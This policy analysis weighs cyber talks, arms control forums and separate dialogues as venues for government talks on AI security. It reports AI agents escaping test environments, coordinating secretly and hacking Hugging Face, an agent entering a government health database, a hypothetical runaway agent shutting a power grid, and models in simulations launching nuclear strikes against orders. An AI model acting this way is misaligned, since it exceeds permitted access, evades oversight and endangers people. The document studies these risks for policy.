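# Where governments should discuss AI security: in cyber and arms control talks or in separate dialogues

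## What the talks are about and where AI security is now discussed

In negotiations between governments, AI security means preventing large-scale harm across borders from the misuse, theft, malfunction or loss of control of AI systems. The subject moved quickly up the diplomatic agenda in 2026. Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of 194 statements at the United Nations General Assembly that September, whereas only five delegations had done so four years earlier. On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, focusing on frontier models, the most capable of their time. Both facts come from the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review of that week's diplomacy.

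Governments disagree about where to hold these talks. They can add AI to existing talks on cybersecurity or on arms control and military affairs, hold a separate dialogue on civilian AI, or include AI in economic talks, as the United States and China have done since 2026.

### The risks on the table

The most familiar risk is the AI-enabled cyberattack. Breaking into a computer system or writing a fraudulent email to fool one particular person used to take hours of skilled work, so attackers had to choose between hitting many targets crudely and a few targets well. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) argued that automation would ease that trade-off. It also predicted that the attacks would be harder to attribute, and a government that cannot tell who attacked it may blame the wrong state.

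A related worry is that AI could help people make biological and chemical weapons. France, which convened the Security Council meeting, argued there that AI makes hazardous expertise more accessible in biology and chemistry as well as in computing. Few people have the skills to make a pathogen or a nerve agent, and a model that answers questions might give others some of the expertise they lack. This argument about access to knowledge does not show that anyone has used AI to build such a weapon.

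Nuclear command is the chain of sensors, communications and people through which a state detects an attack and orders a launch. Software can sift warning data faster than officers can, so armed forces have a reason to put AI into the chain. But the software could misread the data or rush a leader who has only minutes to decide. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As he described it, the agreement covers military decisions in general and does not single out nuclear weapons.

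Another concern is the theft of trained models. A trained model is a file of numbers, so whoever copies the file has the capability without the cost of developing it. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that a company that keeps its model in its own data centres and sells access can limit the speed of use and forbid malicious use. A thief escapes both controls. They also mentioned a slower method, in which an outsider reconstructs a model by querying it.

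The newest topic is AI agents that act outside their instructions. An agent carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using other software. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed on the day of the Security Council meeting that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Such incidents can happen without a hostile state or criminal behind them.

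These risks affect relations between governments differently. A criminal with a capable model or a runaway AI agent threatens both the United States and China, so each gains from being warned. In cases of theft, each may suspect the other. Only governments can decide what role AI plays in their nuclear command. A single forum is unlikely to suit all of these issues equally well.

### One product and the vocabulary around it

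Some companies sell AI models that find flaws in software. A bank's engineers can use such a model to find and repair weak points in the bank's code, and an intruder can use the same model, unaltered, to find those weak points and break in. Brundage and colleagues gave software of this sort as an example of "dual-use" technology, a term that covers anything with both peaceful and military uses or, more loosely, both beneficial and harmful ones. "Repurposable civilian capability" is a narrower term that fits the model better. It means a technology that firms build and sell for ordinary use and that someone can turn to military or criminal use with little change.

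Suppose two rival governments worry about this model. They could promise never to use such models against each other's power grids. This would be arms control, meaning agreed limits between rivals on weapons or their use, with or without a way to check compliance. Verification, or checking that the other party keeps the agreement, would be difficult because an inspector who examined the model would find exactly what the bank bought.

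A more modest step would be for two governments to exchange the phone numbers of their officials on duty. Diplomats call this a confidence-building measure, which lowers the risk of misreading without limiting any capability. If one government then calls the other with a prompt, factual warning that an AI system has caused or may cause serious harm, the call is an incident notification. If the other government refuses to answer until the caller relaxes its export controls on chips, that is issue linkage, which makes progress in one negotiation depend on events or concessions in another.

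Diplomats also sort talks by who takes part. Track One means official talks, Track Two means unofficial talks between experts, and Track 1.5 mixes officials with outsiders. Experts who speak only for themselves can try out an idea without committing anyone, but a promise that binds a government has to come through Track One.

### What a dialogue can produce

The least that talks can produce is a shared vocabulary, and even that takes effort. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the White House said they had agreed to say "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Two months later, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua still used "AI" when reporting Xi's remarks, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

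Exchanging working practices requires a little more of governments. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

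Norms go beyond notification. Diplomats usually use the term to mean voluntary rules of conduct, so a state that breaks one damages its reputation but faces no court penalty. The Global Mechanism, the permanent UN forum on the security of information and communications technology, devoted part of its first plenary meeting in July 2026 to norms and part to a directory of contact points, which is a confidence-building measure. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, summarizes the meeting on its web page *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*.

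Binding limits are the hardest outcome for talks to achieve, and they are currently rare. New START, the treaty that limited the arsenals of the two largest nuclear powers, Russia and the United States, expired in February 2026. Three months later, negotiators at a UN conference on nuclear weapons removed from their draft a direct call for the two countries to begin work on a successor, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Anyone hoping for an AI treaty modelled on New START has to consider that both countries let it lapse.

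### How the forum shapes the talks

The choice of forum determines who attends. Companies and researchers may apply to take part in the Global Mechanism and are admitted if no state objects. They can speak, but only states negotiate and decide, under the rules that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, sets out. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that US and Chinese officials discussed AI in September 2026 during consultations on economic and trade issues. On the American side, the Treasury Secretary has given the fullest public explanation of that dialogue.

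A forum's agenda depends on its mandate and its membership. The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, deals with civilian AI. On the opening day, Secretary-General António Guterres conceded that "AI does not respect that line" between civilian and military use, because the same models and chips had moved onto the battlefield (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). Organizers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group that put capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. So a government that brings a security problem to a universal forum may well find that most other governments there are more interested in capacity-building.

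The talks also differ in what can block progress. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, discussed weapons that select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains that the convention works by consensus, so a single opponent could have blocked them. The parties agreed to work for two more years towards an instrument, but left its legal nature open. The UN's disarmament chief called this result a "significant achievement" in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

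A dispute over one country can also block agreement on an entire text. The conference that reviews the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May 2026 without agreement among its 191 parties, the third failure in a row. Its chair did not say who had blocked consensus, according to WTOP News' *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to a single regional issue, Iran, and says that the 2015 and 2022 conferences failed in the same way. The final document needs unanimous approval, and the parties last adopted one in 2010, according to the Jiji Press report *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). If such a document included a paragraph on AI, a dispute over another issue could prevent its adoption.

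A great power may also refuse to let a forum make decisions. At the Security Council meeting, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in July that agreement among 193 member states is "almost impossible". *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) calls her remark one of the most honest admissions of that week's AI summit. Two governments talking alone don't need such broad agreement, but either can end the talks by itself, and the rest of the world has no say in them.

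Five forums now have some claim on the subject.

| Forum | Members | Mandate | Decision rule | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Mechanism | UN member states | Security of information and communications technology; responsible state behaviour | Only states decide; admitting an outsider to whom a state objects takes consensus | UNODA |
| UN expert group on autonomous weapons | The weapons convention has 128 parties | Develop an instrument within two years and recommend its legal nature | Consensus, so one state can block | A News; Khaama Press |
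| Nuclear review process | 191 parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Review of the treaty | Unanimous approval of the final document | WTOP News; *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to every government; 170 countries attended in 2026 | Discussion of how to govern civilian AI | A forum for discussion in which each government has an equal seat | IT-Online; Donmez |
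| US-China dialogue | Two governments | Shared risks, misunderstandings, testing practices, incident alerts | Both must agree | The Straits Times |

### The question in 2018

Well before governments had any dialogue on AI, researchers were asking which institutions could deal with AI security. Brundage and colleagues, 26 authors from universities, research centres, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other organisations, wrote their report after a 2017 workshop in Oxford. In a closing appendix of open questions, they asked how suitable existing institutions would be for preventing AI security problems, and how far the task would need new ones "founded on novel principles or innovative structures".

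They meant institutions in general and were not comparing diplomatic forums, since the neighbouring questions are about government departments, market actors and legal liability. In a question closer to diplomacy, they asked whether to consider international agreements as tools "to incentivize collaboration on AI security", which is a gentler purpose than limiting what anyone may build.

The appendix also names four technologies whose history might be worth studying: chemicals that can go into weapons or explosives, biological engineering, cryptography and nuclear technology. Governments and scientists have developed soft norms for these technologies, such as review before publication, and hard law, such as export controls. Brundage and colleagues thought cryptography was the most similar to AI, because both run on general-purpose hardware, consist of algorithms rather than objects, have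 a very wide range of legitimate uses, and can protect as well as harm. Export controls on cryptography had gone badly, and they warned that governments might use the same controls on AI by default. They thought governments should avoid doing so or proceed very cautiously.

They took a different idea, monitoring inputs, from nuclear and chemical agreements. Inspectors track fissile material and chemical plants, and the obvious counterpart for AI is computing hardware. They left open whether anyone could monitor the world's computers and whether video game consoles should count. They also didn't settle what a government would govern: the whole field, particular algorithms, the hardware, the software or the data.

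The 2018 report covered only deliberate misuse, not accidents, whereas the Security Council in 2026 also discussed loss of human control. This broader scope matters for the list of analogies because, of the four technologies on it, only biological engineering can produce something that spreads without anyone deciding to spread it.

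## The case for putting AI into cybersecurity talks

The best-known AI incidents of 2026, at Hugging Face and in an Australian health database, were computer intrusions. Governments have been negotiating about intrusions for almost three decades, and they already have agreed rules of conduct and a list of officials to call. Supporters of this option see little reason to create separate rules and contacts for intrusions by AI agents.

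Australia came close to making this argument at the UN in July 2026. Its delegate said that existing tools such as international law and confidence-building measures are "well placed to help States meet these threats", and the threats he went on to describe included AI (Permanent Mission of Australia to the United Nations, *Australian Statement on Existing and Potential Threats*, 2026).

Staffing is another reason to include AI in cybersecurity talks, especially for small countries. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* points out that some delegations don't have enough people to cover two groups that meet in parallel within one forum, which leaves them "formally included and practically excluded". A separate forum for AI would presumably give the same people even more meetings to cover.

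### From expert groups to a permanent forum

UN talks on the security of information and communications technology (ICT) go back to 1998, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. From 2004, six successive Groups of Governmental Experts, made up of officials from a limited number of countries, did much of the work. The 2015 group proposed eleven voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour, which the UN later confirmed, as CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2026* recounts. In 2019 the UN opened the discussion to all its members by creating an open-ended working group. Russia initiated both formats, according to the Russian business daily Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии*.

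The working group's second cycle ended in July 2025 with a consensus decision to set up a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. Digital Watch's *First substantive session of the UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity* lists the Mechanism's five fields of work, or "pillars". Under the threats pillar, governments describe the attacks they face. Another pillar covers norms, and a third covers confidence-building measures such as the directory of contact points. The international law pillar covers how binding law, such as the UN Charter, applies to computer networks. The last pillar, capacity-building, means helping states that lack the staff or equipment to defend themselves.

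The Mechanism makes every decision by consensus, and in March 2026 that rule stopped it from adopting an agenda for its July meeting. Iran and Russia wanted the wording of one item to follow a particular paragraph of the founding text, and the EU and Canada refused. The Chair, Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador, got agreement on an agenda, which also covers 2027, only when the July meeting opened. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), a machine transcript of the week's meetings, records the decision. At the same session, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, gave a more favourable view of consensus. She said that ICT security stood out among her responsibilities as an area where states had "regularly sought and found consensus solutions", even in bad times.

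The Mechanism runs in five-year cycles. The plenary meets annually for the first four years. In the fifth, a review conference can change how the Mechanism works, but does not decide whether it continues. Two thematic groups also meet each year for more technical discussion than is possible in a plenary of 193 delegations.

The thematic groups have their first meetings on 7–11 December 2026 in New York. According to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity dedicated thematic groups (DTGs) 2026*, one deals with specific challenges in ICT security and the other with capacity-building. UNIDIR reports that the group on challenges will discuss emerging threats and technological developments that affect critical infrastructure. This topic could include AI, although it does not mention it. Australia and Egypt will steer that group. Malaysia and the Netherlands will steer the capacity-building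 group, which will discuss the basic capacities a state needs to protect critical infrastructure. López began assembling a pool of experts in September and sent out guiding questions in mid-November.

The groups are informal and can't make decisions, and governments haven't agreed on how the results should reach the plenary. The *EU Statement* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), suggests that the co-facilitators report orally and pass on written texts only where states agree on them. Brazil wants to add a short formal session to the groups for taking decisions. A single government could still stop the 2027 plenary from adopting whatever the groups recommend on AI in December. The EU noted that one advantage of informality is that delegates can take part remotely. That would ease the staffing problem a little.

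### What states said about AI in July 2026

AI came up mostly under the threats pillar. Many speakers said it was making cyberattacks easier to carry out, and few disagreed.

In the United Nations transcript of 20 July, Mexico raised the weaknesses of AI systems themselves, including the security of models and the integrity of their data. Algeria argued that the digital divide could become a security divide if a few actors hold the most advanced AI-enabled cyber capabilities. The next day France made a similar point about frontier models, adding that only some states can assess the risks of these models independently. France wanted the thematic groups to examine how the existing voluntary norms apply.

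Türkiye offered something closer to a programme. It asked the Mechanism to consider:

- shared assessments of AI-enabled threats;
- voluntary norms and safeguards for developing and deploying high-capacity models;
- responsible access to the most sensitive capabilities;
- structured information sharing on AI-enabled incidents;
- closer coordination with international work on AI governance.

The incident item fits most easily into existing cyber practice because governments already exchange information about attacks. The items on development and access would require cyber diplomats to discuss decisions that AI companies make before any attack happens.

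New Zealand wanted the Mechanism to have a narrower role. In the United Nations transcript of 21 July, it noted that other UN processes were already working on AI and said the Mechanism should only build a shared understanding of what AI means for cybersecurity. Israel and the digital rights group Access Now also warned against duplication, though Access Now's *Oral statement at the United Nations Global Mechanism on ICT security* asked the Mechanism to recognise that AI tools have serious security flaws of their own.

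*China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), which China submitted to the plenary, argued that AI and other emerging technologies lower the threshold for cyberattacks and for conflict between countries. It called for new international rules that keep pace with technology and for a global system to test and assess the risks of large AI models. It also objected to "small-circle governance" replacing international governance. According to Kommersant, China's delegate was more specific in the hall, criticising Western states for discussing the capabilities of frontier models in a narrow circle when the subject called for a multilateral format with all interested parties.

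Two months later, Chinese officials were discussing AI with the Americans alone. A government can consistently want both forums, but China evidently doesn't regard the UN as the only proper place to discuss AI. Its paper also had aims beyond security. The Chinese foreign ministry's *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026) presented "digital sovereignty" as a new principle and included in it each country's right to choose its own AI products without pressure to take sides. That seems to be at least partly about markets and export controls.

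In its national statement on 21 July, the United States discussed the voluntary norms and governments that attack other countries' infrastructure, but did not mention AI. This is a problem for anyone who wants the Mechanism to become the main forum for AI security, because many of the companies that build frontier models are American.

### Two norms and an agent that nobody ordered

A concrete case makes it easier to judge the claim that the rules already exist. Suppose a company in country A is testing an AI agent. The agent escapes its test environment, enters the network of a power company in country B and shuts down part of it. No official in A ordered this or knew about it.

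One of the eleven norms is that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts using ICTs. It is fairly easy to tell whose territory is involved if the agent runs on servers in A. If the company rents its computing power in a third country, the attack comes from there, and that country's government may not know about the test.

"Internationally wrongful act" is a harder condition to meet. In international law the term normally means that a state has breached an obligation, and here no state has acted, so on a strict reading the norm doesn't apply. The CircleID opinion piece *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* defends a broader reading, in which the norm is part of a general legal duty of due diligence. Under that duty, a state must also deal with armed groups on its soil and with industrial pollution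 that crosses its border. Pollution is the closer comparison for a runaway agent, since it can harm a neighbour without anyone intending harm.

The norm also contains the word "knowingly", so A's government does not breach it while unaware of the agent. Once B calls, A knows, and a failure to act would count against it. The UN expert group of 2021 expected a state to take reasonable steps after learning of such an act, but did not expect it to monitor everything on its territory. CircleID's article notes that states still have to work out how much knowledge triggers the duty. A's government may know in general terms that its AI companies test agents that can hack. If that were enough, the norm would amount to a duty to supervise AI laboratories, and governments probably did not think they were accepting one in 2015.

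So the territory norm arguably covers the hours after B's warning, when it gives A a reason to make the company stop the agent. It does much less to prevent the escape. States have also never applied the norm, according to CircleID, which gives the example of online fraud compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos that have taken an estimated $75 billion from victims since 2020. Those compounds have known addresses, so it's hard to be confident that governments would act faster against software that can move between servers.

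The norm on critical infrastructure fits the case even less well. As the American delegate restated it in July, states should not "conduct or knowingly support malicious cyber activity targeting critical infrastructure". A's government didn't conduct the attack, and it would be knowingly supporting it only if it found out what the agent was doing and kept helping the company. The 2015 wording also refers to activity that intentionally damages infrastructure, and nobody at the company intended any damage. A companion norm, under which each state should protect its own critical infrastructure, is more useful here, because a power company needs good defences whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent.

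The answer would be different if A's armed forces ran the agent. States are generally responsible for what their own organs do, even when those organs exceed their orders, so A could not easily disown what the agent did.

For the company's agent, the contact directory may matter more than either norm, because A gets the knowledge from B's call. But governments don't seem to rely on the directory when a dispute is serious. In July, Russia complained that the European states accusing it of cyberattacks had not used the directory. Germany replied that it had raised the matter through direct bilateral channels, and France said it had exhausted the appropriate ones. EU Cyber Direct says the Mechanism is likely to turn the directory into a working crisis-communication tool in the near term, which implies that it isn't one yet. The officials in the directory would also need to know whom to call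 at an AI company.

### The 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi

The main bilateral precedent dates from September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised in Washington that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage. The promise covered trade secrets and other confidential business information but not ordinary espionage, which both countries continued. The two governments also agreed to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with cybercrime, and they set up a regular ministerial dialogue with a hotline.

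Supporters of cyber talks can point out that two rivals agreed on a rule about civilian companies through a narrow channel while relations were tense. The usual evidence that the rule worked is *Red Line Drawn*, a 2016 report by the security company FireEye. FireEye examined 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese state interests. The number of networks it saw them compromising fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

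However, the timing weakens this evidence, because the decline was visible from the middle of 2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye itself thought several causes contributed, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hacking and American pressure. In May 2014 the United States had indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, and in the weeks before the summit it was openly considering sanctions. The counts also include only the intrusions that FireEye detected, so they would fall whether hackers stopped or just became more careful. By late 2018 a senior US National Security Agency official was saying publicly that China was breaking the agreement.

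At most, the counts show that the agreement may have reinforced a decline that was already under way. It could also have given China a dignified way to stop doing something that had become harmful to its interests. Either effect would have some value, but both depend on pressure from outside the talks.

The text would help with only some AI problems. A trained model is presumably confidential business information, so a government would break the promise by stealing one to benefit its own companies, but not by stealing it for its armed forces. The promise also covers only what governments do or knowingly support, so, like the UN norms, it doesn't cover a company's AI agent acting on its own. The hotline would still help in that case, because an official can use it to report an intrusion before anyone knows who or what is responsible.

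### What cyber talks leave out

Cyber diplomats have a stronger basis for discussing AI in the Mechanism than they had in the working group that preceded it. That group had no mandate for AI, according to EU Cyber Direct. Its final report still included the need to keep AI systems and their training data secure, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The Mechanism is permanent, so it can take up questions that didn't exist when governments created it, and both López and Nakamitsu mentioned AI in their opening speeches. Giving AI priority is still hard, because it has to share a week of plenary time each year with ransomware, undersea cables, spyware and quantum computing.

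The objection about scope is more serious, because AI security includes events that aren't cyber incidents in the usual sense. A model could help someone make a pathogen without breaking into any computer. A company could also lose control of a model inside its own network without affecting computers in other countries.

Supporters can reply that model theft and runaway hacking agents are cyber incidents, and that governments should start with the cases they have already seen. Some of Türkiye's ideas would also have effects outside cybersecurity. For example, a company that restricts access to its most capable model makes both hacking and biological misuse harder. But Türkiye offered these ideas as responses to ICT threats, within the Mechanism's existing mandate, and cyber specialists are not the obvious people to judge what a model knows about pathogens. The reply supports using the forum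 for part of AI security, but not for all of it.

States also disagree about whether new rules should be legally binding, as Russia and a number of others want, or stay voluntary, as most Western states, led by the United States, insist. The American delegate said in July that as long as some members were attacking others, "a legally binding agreement is impossible". The dispute need not stop work on incident notification, which doesn't require a treaty. Russia wants governments to use the contact directory, and the United States says it wants to advance confidence-building measures.

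Even so, governments now mistrust each other over procedure too. They argued for months over who should appoint the co-facilitators of the thematic groups, and they blocked more than half of the outside organisations that applied to attend. EU Cyber Direct adds that the old working groups agreed on texts partly because they faced a deadline. The Mechanism has none, so a government that dislikes a proposal on AI can keep putting off a decision.

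However, the Mechanism has a link to AI governance that its predecessors lacked, because its chair, López, currently also co-chairs the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. She could coordinate the two processes' agendas, draw on the same experts and treat help for poorer countries as one task, as EU Cyber Direct recommends. That would address some of the concern about duplication and might spare small delegations from having the same discussion twice. But this depends on López holding both posts, and the Mechanism's chair rotates every two years.

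## The case for putting AI into arms control and military talks

Supporters of this option argue that the people who already negotiate about weapons should also handle AI. Cyber diplomats can discuss an AI agent that breaks into a power company, but they aren't expected to settle what software may do in a missile battery or a nuclear command post, where errors could kill far more people than any computer intrusion has. Armed forces have already used AI to plan and target strikes in the Middle East and Ukraine, according to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), a proposal from the Washington think tank CNAS.

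Arms control diplomats have relevant experience. They assume that the other side may cheat, so they look for commitments that each government can check or would want to keep anyway. They also have crisis lines and duty officers, who could pass on warnings about AI much as they do warnings about missile tests.

### What AI researchers could add

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks before, but that neither its diplomacy nor its technical methods are ready for AI. They therefore want AI researchers to take a leading role in developing new methods, together with arms control experts. Fujimoto and Benz work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and presented their position paper at a leading machine learning conference.

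Supporters draw part of their evidence from simulations. In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, five language models played the leaders of rival nations. All five escalated at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, although peaceful actions were more common. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found that some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. These were text simulations with models that are now out of date, so they are weak evidence of how a real military system would behave, but they give governments a reason to ask which decisions their rivals have handed to software.

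The paper's argument about accidents is stronger. When a weapon kills people by mistake, governments calm the situation by explaining what went wrong and how they will prevent a repeat. If an AI model made the mistake, the government that used it may be unable to explain either, and the other government may not believe it was a mistake. Fujimoto and Benz therefore want governments to agree on how to communicate about such failures before they deploy autonomous weapons. They add that each government has an interest in its rival keeping humans in control, even if it doesn't trust those humans, because handing control to AI could be worse. Governments that don't trust each other could then still agree on human control out of self-interest.

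The paper acknowledges that nobody can yet inspect a model and show that it won't escalate a crisis, and that a government opening its systems to inspection may reveal weaknesses to an enemy. It accepts that it may be too early for AI arms control, and points to confidence-building measures as another tool. For the longer term, it suggests studying whether governments could verify limits on only the computing power used for military AI, which would spare civilian industry. But the paper also describes defence contractors forming partnerships with leading AI companies, so it may be hard to tell which computers are military.

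### A proposal for US-China military talks

The CNAS proposal, which Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler wrote in May 2026 before Trump travelled to Beijing, is more modest in that it doesn't ask for limits on what either side may build. Trump and Xi would first reaffirm that humans control nuclear weapons, and experts from both governments would then work out what this means in practice. The leaders would also extend the discussion to conventional weapons and leave the details to the newly revived talks between the two armed forces.

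Stokes and Remler give two examples of what officers might discuss: an AI system that launches a cyberattack against the wrong target, and an autonomous drone ship that collides with another country's. In both cases, the victim has to decide quickly whether the incident was an accident. Officers who have already explained to each other how they use such systems are more likely to judge correctly.

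Stokes and Remler expect two objections. The first is that talks encourage concessions to China. They reply that diplomats can also use talks to deliver firm warnings. The second is that an agreement would constrain the United States more than China, which has a poor record of keeping bilateral promises. They answer that the United States already has a policy on military AI, so its diplomats can promote responsible behaviour without giving up capabilities. Their answer addresses concerns about American freedom of action better than those about Chinese compliance.

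CNAS also calls military AI "the most tractable issue" in the relationship, because both countries want to avoid unintended escalation. It argues that distrust over COVID-19 and surveillance, along with fierce competition between companies, hinders cooperation on civilian AI. Events have not fully supported this view. Karson and Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that the first subject Bessent announced for discussion after the Beijing visit was how to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Agreement on human involvement in military decisions came later, in November, and the Treasury Secretary again made the announcement.

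### What the autonomous weapons group produced

The longest-running talks on military AI take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years, with a Group of Governmental Experts doing the detailed work. In 2023 they told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair then drafted a text and revised it between sessions. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

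On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its report by consensus. The report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Governments had argued about definitions for years, so agreeing on any shared wording was an achievement.

*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) shows that the wording is looser than it looks. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would have been excluded, because the battery can fire without it. The final text covers components "operating together", which could include much of a network of sensors and analytical software. Governments might have to review the legality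 of some of these components as if they were weapons, even though they are not, because the law of war requires a legal review of new weapons. This question could arise for a general-purpose AI model that sorts images for an army, so even a group with a mandate for weapons encounters civilian technology.

On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations. Seven countries from different regions, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, wanted a draft protocol within a year. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the CCW committee, proposed 15 days of negotiations a year in 2027 and 2028.

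Negotiators weakened this proposal night by night at the review conference in November, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He is not neutral, because he belongs to a group that campaigns for new law, but his account of the drafts is detailed. Negotiators first changed the "protocol" to a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain, and later to an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on the last night, the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

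Russia had also disrupted the procedure with objections to the rules, which forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). A diplomat from a country that wanted binding rules called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse". A News reports that the conference ended without reviewing how states implement the existing convention.

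Some observers and former military officers want willing states to negotiate outside the convention. Those states could probably finish sooner, but without the countries whose weapons matter most. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (AP, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

### Declarations and summits

Voluntary declarations avoid the veto because a government that objects can decline to sign. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration of principles for the responsible military use of AI. By CNAS's count in May 2026, 54 other countries supported it. China and Russia did not join, so it mainly records what the United States and its partners say they would do anyway. CNAS sees it as a starting point for talks with China, but Xi is unlikely to adopt an American text unchanged.

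Support has fallen for the documents produced by a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). More than 50 countries endorsed the document from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed the one from Seoul a year later. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. By the end of the month 40 had signed, but not the United States or China, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. The Spanish government's list for REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45.

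The signatories include France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom, which all have nuclear weapons, and Ukraine, which has more recent experience of drone warfare than almost any other country. Russia, India, Israel and the two largest AI powers did not sign.

The document is not binding and its 20 principles are fairly mild. They affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and call for clear chains of command, testing and training. States would share information about their national oversight "where consistent with national security", so each could decide how much to reveal. But the principles were more concrete than those of the earlier summits, which made some governments uncomfortable, according to Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process. Delegates also mentioned tension between the United States and its European allies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans,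 described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear that adversaries won't accept them.

RSIS doubts whether there will be a fourth summit. Meanwhile, the UN has begun its own discussions of military AI, which *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) counts as a new forum. Governments that want to discuss the subject evidently have enough places to do it, but the strongest military powers are not taking part in commitments that go beyond general principles.

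### Human control over nuclear weapons

The most notable exception came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. CNAS says this took a year of diplomacy. The statement did not require either government to give up a weapon, and neither has a way to check that the other complies.

The statement also covers only the final decision, not the information behind it. In September 1983 the Soviet warning system reported five American missiles heading for the country. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack to his leaders. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Fujimoto and Benz use the story to show the value of human control, but it also shows how much depends on the information that reaches the human. They note that the Pentagon's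 strategy for linking its command systems includes nuclear command and relies on AI to analyse incoming data. A president could make every nuclear decision personally and still act on an AI system's mistake.

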